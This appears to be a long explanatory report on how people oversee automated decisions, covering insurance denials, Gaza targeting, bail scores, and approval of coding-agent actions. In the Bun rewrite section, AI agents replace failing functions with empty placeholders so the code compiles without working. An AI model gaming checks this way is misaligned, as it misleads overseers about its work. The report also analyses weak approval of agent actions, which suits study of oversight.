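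Later evaluations are mostly favourable. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises work that the county commissioned from Stanford researchers. They compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool's introduction with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Staff investigated more high-risk and fewer low-risk children, and removals from home fell. The tool may not explain all of these changes, because other policies changed over the same years and the later period overlaps with the COVID-19 pandemic.

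The Stanford researchers estimated that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, which was not statistically significant. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) found a statistically significant reduction of 46%. Two of these three researchers helped build the tool. Fogliato and colleagues, using only the first 17 months of data, had found no effect on the gap.

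*Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises a more critical 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union. The analysis found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. The first finding conflicts with the evaluations of how staff used the tool, but it is consistent with the larger racial gap that researchers calculated for the score alone.

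A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado provides the strongest evidence that such a score can help. Giving workers access to the tool reduced children's injury-related hospitalisations by 29% without increasing the overall rate of investigation. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access also reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. Because workers could choose whether to consult the score and how to use it, the trial shows that the tool can augment their judgment, but not how often they caught its errors.

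### A randomised trial with a judge

Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithmic risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, the judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return to court. The algorithm recommends one or the other, and the researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received its output.

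It is hard to measure whether this improved the decisions. A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court, or by imposing bail on someone who would have done neither. Researchers can count only the first kind of error, because nobody sees what people given bail would have done if released without it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) solves this by comparing the two randomised groups, which on average contain the same share of people who would cause no trouble if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, the judge must have imposed needless bail on that many fewer people in that group. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows the calculation.

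| Decision and outcome | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, caused trouble | 140 | 130 |
| Released, caused no trouble | 560 | 590 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

For every 1,000 cases, the judge makes 40 fewer errors with the score: 10 fewer bad releases and 30 fewer needless bail decisions for people who would cause no trouble if released. The total number of errors in either group is unknown.

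The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision. The judge in Dane County could also order monitoring or drug testing. If the score influenced those orders, released people in the two groups might behave differently for reasons unrelated to bail. Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the judge imposed bail on some people who would have been released under the score alone, so researchers can only calculate a range of possible results.

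In the real trial, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. The score alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, though the score may have made the judge more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men it rated as risky. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

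The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Many of those departures were probably improvements, since the score alone did worse, and the preliminary analysis suggested that the recommendations were often too severe. The judge therefore seems to have been a useful check on the score without getting much help from it. In Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who were better than the AI improved further, on average, with its help.

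Judges may still miss particular kinds of error. Fogliato and colleagues cite a Maryland study of sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they became more lenient when the recommendation was too low. Hotline staff in Allegheny County had the opposite weakness, correcting low scores far more readily than high ones. A test of either group would therefore be misleading if it planted errors in only one direction.

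## Approvals given in seconds: insurance claims and military targets

Staff on Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline have about half an hour for a call and its report, and can look up the family's records themselves. In two other cases, qualified people reportedly approved decisions within seconds, without looking at the evidence behind them. Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed refusals to pay for medical tests, and Israeli intelligence officers approved people in Gaza as targets for bombing. Internal company records support much of the Cigna account. The account of the Israeli army comes mainly from unnamed officers, and the army disputes it.

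### Cigna's batch denials

In many US states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. A nurse usually screens the claim first, and the process can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Cigna therefore used to find it cheaper to pay for a low-cost test than to question the claim.

Its PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") changed that. The system uses a list, more than a decade old, of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. An algorithm marks claims that don't match the list for denial, and a doctor signs the denials in batches. The matching is much simpler than the AI used in hospitals, but here too a doctor approves or rejects a machine's proposal.

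In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through the PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds "to do 50 at a time". According to internal records, one doctor denied 121,000 of the claims, and three doctors accounted for most of the total. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

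One denied claim was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician, and the test had confirmed that he lacked the vitamin. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

PxDx saved money only because the doctors' review cost almost nothing. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list that it had been paying for without review. A company presentation estimated that PxDx would reject 17,800 claims a year for the test and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejected claim, and Cigna added the test. An ordinary review, at a few hundred dollars per claim, would have cost more than it saved.

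### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain. Cigna argues that a denial withholds payment but not care, because the review happens after treatment.

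PxDx could speed up payment for claims that match the list and still reject the others without a real review. The presentation about the nerve test shows that Cigna expected at least one addition to the list to produce thousands of new denials. The count of 300,000 is a little less certain, because the spreadsheet column is labeled only "PxDx" and it was former doctors who explained that it counts denials. There is no public estimate of how many denials were wrong.

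ProPublica later reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had written to Cigna about PxDx. Rodgers cited figures on prior authorisation, the approval some insurers require before treatment, showing that about 80% of challenged denials were overturned. She argued that if Cigna's commercial plans had similar rates, PxDx was making customers pay for care their insurance should cover. The comparison is weak because PxDx is a different kind of review, carried out after treatment.

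Two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they argue that Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, while Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding. In March 2025, the court dismissed some of the lawsuit's claims and let others proceed.

It matters whether PxDx checks coding or makes medical judgments. ProPublica notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, have a system that automatically stops payment for wrongly coded claims, but they do not use it to reject claims on medical grounds. But Cigna made a medical judgment when its letter to van Terheyden said his test was not "medically necessary".

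### Laws and rules that require a clinician

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI or other software deny care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's clinical history and circumstances. This requirement addresses the main fault that former employees describe in PxDx, which is that doctors decided without seeing patients' records. But the law sets no minimum time for the review, and a doctor who opens the file may still defer to the software.

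The US government has been testing AI in prior authorisation since January 2026. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial covers more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states. Hanson's November 2026 Newsweek report, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes how private technology companies review the requests. Doctors can skip the request and treat the patient first, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

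The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to conduct a medical review before a company refuses a request on coverage grounds. The clinician has to "confirm" that the request fails Medicare's criteria, wording that suggests a refusal has already been proposed. The company should normally decide within three days and must explain a refusal in detail. The requesting doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

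These are better safeguards than PxDx appears to have had, but the companies have a financial interest in refusals. CMS pays them for refusals that stand after any resubmission or appeal, based on average Medicare spending on the service, whereas it pays the contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews. A WISeR company therefore has a reason to avoid wrong refusals that doctors will contest, but it still earns money from the ones they accept.

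The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for records of the trial. The records show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients, according to EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) cites 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait from the same records. Without the number of requests, the count of denials does not show whether the companies refuse too often.

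Hanson describes a second batch of records, which contains warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. The company there accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS told the company in Washington state that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The letters do not show that patients lost care they needed. But in a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks for approval alone.

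*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the programme's first six months. Compared with other states, use of steroid injections in the spine fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20%. Medicare considers these services prone to waste, so some of the reduction may be beneficial. But the same fall could result from careful review, from reviewers approving every proposed refusal, or from doctors avoiding the paperwork by no longer offering the procedures.

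None of these figures measures the clinicians' review. To show whether it is meaningful, CMS would need to publish how long clinicians spend on proposed refusals, how often they reject them, and how many of the refusals they approve turn out to be wrong.

### Lavender as the officers described it

*'Lavender'*, Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described how the Israeli army chose bombing targets in the first weeks of the Gaza war. The account relies on six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that an AI system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The system had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched for the same characteristics in the rest of the population.

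The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it was right about affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time, and the army then authorised its general use. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets, most of them junior.

In earlier wars, the army had reserved strikes on private homes for a few dozen senior commanders, and officers had checked each person's role and address at length. For the junior militants on Lavender's list, the officers said, they no longer had to examine the intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. To confirm identity, they checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women. A senior officer, B., said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart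 from being a stamp of approval". Civilian deaths were estimated separately before the strike, but the officers said that this was also largely automated.

Checking for a man's voice can reveal that Lavender has marked a woman by mistake, but it misses what B. described as the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

### The army's denial

The army rejected much of this. The table compares the officers' claims with the army's reply, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

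| Question | Officers' account | Army's account |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | An AI system that rates how likely people are to be militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Does it produce targets? | It marked up to 37,000 people | It is not a list of people the army may attack |
| What does the analyst do? | Takes about 20 seconds to check that the target is a man | Independently verifies that the target meets the legal definition |
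| How does the army weigh civilian deaths? | For a time, a fixed limit of up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant | An individual assessment for each strike |

The two accounts of the analyst's work could both be accurate, because the army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Records of the checks could show whether they are, but the army has not given outsiders access to its systems. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims without such access, though the evidence suggests that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

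The army's denial that Lavender is an AI system is harder to accept. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of an army AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture, so this evidence does not depend on the unnamed officers. A few days after the investigation appeared, an army spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about targets, according to UPI (2024).

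Human Rights Watch (2024) later found that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and rough approximations. This supports the concern about mistaken targets but does not show how long officers spent checking each target. A follow-up by +972 Magazine repeats the 20 seconds and the 10% error rate from the same officers, so it does not independently confirm either figure.

### What time per decision can show

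The time reviewers spend on a decision limits how much they can examine. Leaving aside the figure of 1.2 seconds, the Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months would have had less than ten seconds for each, even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days. That is too little time to read a patient's file and weigh a medical judgment.

A short review can still be careful if the reviewer sees the relevant evidence. The German radiologists found cancers even among scans they read in a median of 16 seconds, but they were looking at the mammograms themselves. The Cigna doctors reportedly had no patient files in front of them, and B. was only checking for a man's voice, which would not have told him whether the man was a militant, however long he listened.

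The 1.2-second figure comes from company records, while the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own habits. Review times are more useful for identifying reviews too short to be real than for setting a minimum. If an insurer required five minutes per claim, a doctor under pressure could leave the file open for five minutes and then sign.

### Pressure to approve

Both organisations tracked how much their reviewers approved. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, although it is unclear whether slow doctors faced consequences. B. said that commanders "really shouted at us" for more targets, and that on days with too few targets the officers lowered the rating at which a person became one.

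Disagreeing took far more effort than approving. To check a doubtful denial, a Cigna doctor would have had to find and read the patient's records, while colleagues signed 50 denials in ten seconds. An Israeli officer who doubted Lavender would have had to go through the raw intelligence on one junior target while thousands of others waited. The officers also said the army had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decision as an order. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these reviewers may have had the formal power to refuse, but they lacked the knowledge to use it well.

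The reviewers also did not have to give reasons for agreeing. Requiring a reason for each case would have made batch signing impossible at Cigna, though a reviewer can always copy the machine-generated reason. Both organisations learned little about their mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. The officers said the army had stopped checking who died in strikes on junior targets, so they did not know whether they had killed the intended person.

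Without feedback on individual strikes, the officers relied on the sample. One said the protocol was to go ahead without being sure the machine was right, because "you know that statistically it's fine". A good random sample can estimate how many people on a list are there by mistake, but it can't identify them. At 90% accuracy, each person on the list has a one in ten chance of being the wrong person before anyone looks further. That risk is a reason to check each person, but the army reportedly stopped doing so on the basis of the sample.

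The 90% accuracy figure also stopped applying once officers lowered the threshold. Suppose Lavender first marks 10,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 more, 30% of them wrongly. The lower threshold alone has raised the error rate for the whole list from 10% to 20%. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police and civil defence workers.

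In both cases, quick approval helped create the workload, so the workload alone does not explain the speed of the reviews. Cigna had previously paid many of the claims that PxDx rejected, and the Israeli army had not previously treated every junior militant as a target to bomb at home. If each approval had required a real examination, Cigna would probably have kept paying for most of the cheap tests, and the army would have had to attack far fewer people on the list.

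### A 10% error rate over 1,000 decisions

If a system is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 decisions contain 100 errors. The table applies this rate to both cases, using the reported review times. The 10% rate is invented for PxDx because its true error rate is unknown. The table also assumes that 5% of wrongly denied patients appeal and that all who appeal win.

| | 1,000 PxDx denials | 1,000 Lavender targets |
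|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 20 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Errors before review | 100 | 100 |
| Errors reversed afterwards | 5 | 0 if the army carries out the strikes |

Checking for a man's voice would not reduce the errors in the second column by much. If ten of the 100 people marked by mistake were women, removing them would lower the error rate from 10% of 1,000 targets to 9.1% of the remaining 990. To reduce the rate to about 1%, officers would have to catch about 90 of the 100 mistakes without rejecting many correct targets, and to do that they would have to examine the intelligence.

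At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 marked by mistake, although it is not known how many people on the list the army attacked. That rate also doesn't count relatives and neighbours killed alongside a correctly identified militant, or families killed in a strike on a home that the target had already left, which several officers said had happened.

### When light review is enough

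Detailed review of every decision would be wasteful. If a decision is simple and easy to reverse, a quick check or none at all may be the best use of people's time. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors, and that everyone gains when insurers avoid paying for unneeded care.

The defence works well for approvals, the part of PxDx that Cigna emphasises. If the system wrongly approves a cheap test, the insurer loses a few hundred dollars and the patient loses nothing. It works less well for denials, because the right decision often depends on more than a simple rule. A list can show that a diagnosis does not match a test, but not whether the patient's doctor had a good reason to order it. Patients can appeal, but Cigna itself estimated that about 95% would not, and van Terheyden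 needed seven months to get his denial reversed even with his medical training. Cigna could have asked the patient's doctor for a missing diagnosis or reason before denying the claim, which would have corrected some errors without a full review.

Even when a matching rule is good enough to decide alone, the doctor's signature adds nothing. It also misleads patients, who may not appeal because they think a doctor has considered their case. If the law allowed it, an insurer that trusts its rule could tell patients that software rejected their claim and make it easy to request a first human review.

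WISeR's refusals are easier to contest because a doctor can resubmit a request as often as necessary. But a patient in pain cannot get back the weeks spent waiting, and the procedures often require a judgment about whether other treatments have failed. Light review of WISeR's approvals is defensible, since a mistake costs Medicare money and may expose a patient to an unnecessary procedure. Light review of refusals is much harder to defend, especially while the companies earn money from them.

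For Lavender, the defence fails on both counts. Deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group is not simple. One officer asked whether a person who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, should count as a member. A strike also cannot be reversed. Another officer argued that in war there is no time to examine every target, so the army has to accept the machine's errors. That may be true of a militant who is about to attack, but by the officers' account, the army followed these people until they were at home with their families, because they were easiest to find there.

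B. offered a better argument, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger distort judgment, and an AI could in principle make fewer mistakes than soldiers choosing targets in that state. But the officers gave no error rate for human analysts working without Lavender, so the comparison remains untested. Even if Lavender was more accurate, analysts could still have caught some of its mistakes by examining the intelligence on each marked person before a strike.

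## Software agents and the people who approve their actions

A programmer who works with an AI agent may also approve hundreds of its proposed actions a day, many within seconds. But the programmer chose the task, can read the exact command awaiting approval and can undo most mistakes, which the Cigna doctors and Israeli officers mostly could not do. Approving each step should therefore work here if it works anywhere.

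### Where a person can step in

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The model generates an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model generates the next one. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or a question for the programmer.

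The agent can ask the programmer for permission before acting. The programmer can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. Someone can then review the finished change, which usually arrives as a pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project's main version).

Permission requests pile up because agents work in small steps. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every file edit and every command. Suppose a programmer asks it to rename a customer field that appears in 100 files. The agent makes 100 edits and runs the tests 20 times, once after every five files. If the tests reveal 40 problems, and each needs another edit and another test run, that adds 80 actions. The programmer receives 200 requests for one dull task. Reviewing each request for ten seconds would take 33 minutes, while clicking "approve" after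 two seconds would take less than seven.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

### What Claude Code users approve

Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. They evidently read some of what the agent shows them, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command to run the tests does.

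The 97% covers only the requests that users still see. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and some of these rules let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users automatically approve actions more often than newer users, but also interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among experienced users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts to when it stops.

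### Declining care or a better method

These figures could mean that people grow used to an agent that is usually right, start approving its requests without checking them, and eventually turn the requests off.

Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. A user who reads every request can refuse a bad action and so rarely has to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop one. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

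The rise in interruptions supports this view less than it seems to. If a turn contains ten permission requests and a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each one, the user will reject at least one in 26% of such turns, far more often than an experienced user interrupts. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or give it missing information in about 3% of turns.

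A low rate of intervention is not necessarily bad. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. A person who answers a good question may prevent an error without having to spot it first.

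To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether people interrupt at the right moments. Independent judges could mark the turns in which an agent had started to go wrong, without knowing which ones the user had interrupted. If experienced users stop more of the faulty turns than beginners do, and leave sound work alone, they are monitoring well. The researchers would have to follow the same people over time, because people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up. They would also have to compare tasks of similar difficulty because, as Anthropic notes, experienced users may take on harder work.

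Planting errors in automatically approved sessions would be a more direct test, and would also show whether people interrupt in time. A programmer who notices a minute late can reverse a bad edit, but not the deletion of a database. In a sample of almost a million agent actions from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the 200 actions in the renaming example would include one or two that could not be undone. A programmer could examine those carefully, but only if the software identified them.

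### A test with planted commands

Anthropic tested whether people who approve each of a software agent's actions catch a planted error. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions and lets the rest proceed. The table is calculated from the published totals.

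| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. An organisation that adds a human approver to an automated check should therefore not assume that the person will catch what the check misses.

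The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so some of the drop may reflect differences between testers. Fatigue cannot be the main problem, because the testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands even early in the session.

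A user who approves 97% of requests rejects 30 in 1,000, so if one in 1,000 is dangerous, that user could in principle be catching every dangerous one. These testers came nowhere near that. But they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and programmers may check commands more carefully when their own work could be destroyed. The test also did not measure how well experienced users monitor an agent that they allow to run. Anthropic, which designed the study, sells the product and benefits if customers leave it running longer.

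In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it resists attacks hidden in web pages and files. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged then that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

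In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The software now goes back to asking a person only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who roughly follows this approach. Kai runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and checks on them when necessary, but goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams.

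Amazon security engineer Eric Brandwine also doubts that repeated approval can work. In an interview relayed in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), he says that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Amazon's alternative combines automated limits with personal accountability, so engineers are responsible for outages their agents cause. Hembree notes that Amazon sells AI agents and gains if customers drop the human checkpoint. Accountability may make engineers more careful about what they let an agent do, but it doesn't give them the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

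### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires, and that this problem is more fundamental than too many requests.

Developers cannot test every sequence of actions a software agent might take before they release it, so the user has to judge its actions as it works, while also trying to get something done. The user has to follow plans, commands and results that appear faster than anyone can read them. Most decisions are routine, which encourages quick, automatic judgement, and people find it hard to switch to careful analysis when an unusual case arrives. Over months, users also get less practice at the work itself, a danger Bainbridge described for plant operators.

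Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thought. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. Anthropic's planted commands support the claim that people pay poor attention when they approve actions repeatedly. The claim about lost skill rests mostly on research outside programming, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays. The colonoscopy studies show how hard it is to establish such a loss, even among doctors whom researchers follow for years.

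*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished slightly faster, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment measured learning in one session, not the loss of existing skills. The effect on oversight is similar, however, because a programmer who has not learned how a library works is poorly equipped to review an agent's use of it.

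Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and shows all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors and tracks how long reviews take |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
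| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several of these remedies together, which makes sense because some would work badly alone. Adding friction to every action would give people more requests to click through. Reviewing changes in batches avoids that, but the agent has already acted by then, so it suits edits that a programmer can reverse. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully. They do not test the remedies on people who oversee agents, and the evidence from medicine is mixed. For example, answering first did not help the doctors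 in the heart-sound experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is under way. Anthropic's data suggest that users are adapting, by approving less and interrupting more. Mitchell and colleagues would want to know whether those users still understand enough of the work to interrupt well, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

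### Reviewing the finished change

If people stop approving individual actions, oversight depends more on the final review. Anthropic reports that business teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If those teams spend the same total time on review, each pull request gets 20% less review time.

Developers can run automated tests on a change before reading it and may be tempted to stop there. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, shows why this is risky. METR had software project maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in a widely used benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their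 decisions. By that measure, an agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks produces acceptable changes on only about 30%.

The agents in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Newer benchmarks test directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. One is FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented for the AI company Cognition in *Introducing FrontierCode*. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, graders use tests that the agent has not seen and a marking scheme written by maintainers, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on version 2.0, with 49.1%. Even the strongest public models therefore still produce much work that an expert must reject or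 repair.

Google says that AI generates three-quarters of its new code and that human developers then review it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*). In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete without help 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

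These figures measure how much work people still do, but not how well they check the agents' work. Google's 88% would include a developer who gave one useful instruction and then approved a faulty result. METR's maintainers rejected many changes, but a rejection rate, like an override rate, does not measure how many faults reviewers missed. Researchers could measure that by planting realistic faults in AI-written pull requests and counting how many get through review.

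### How tests replaced reading in the Bun rewrite

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines. One engineer supervised the translation, which took 11 days, an average of about 48,700 original lines a day. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

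Nobody could have read the whole change in that time. It added 1,009,272 lines, almost 92,000 a day. Someone reading for ten hours a day would have had to read about two and a half lines every second. At 400 lines an hour, a fairly brisk pace for careful review, reading it once would take 63 working weeks.

Sumner replaced most of that reading with other checks. The most important was Bun's existing test suite, which could run on both versions because it is written in a third language, TypeScript. On one Linux system, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The team didn't skip or delete any tests, and Sumner confirmed by hand that they were running. He also had the agents keep the structure of the old code, so that each Rust file could be compared with its Zig original. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had affected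 Bun.

For every copy of the model that wrote code, at least two others checked the code for faults before the tests could run. These reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer found that code that compiled and looked plausible would free the same memory twice. Separate reviewers avoid being swayed by the writer's justification, but copies of one model may still miss the same faults.

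Sumner mainly oversaw the process. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 files. During the full run, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. For example, when asked to make the code compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, so the code compiled without doing the work. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. Sumner also checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the versions, and read a lot of the code alongside the original.

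By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced and the tests had missed. One came from an instruction that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of release builds, so the program worked for developers and failed for some users. Another came from a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. It reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The number was labelled as a placeholder in a comment beside it, so a person reading that line would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

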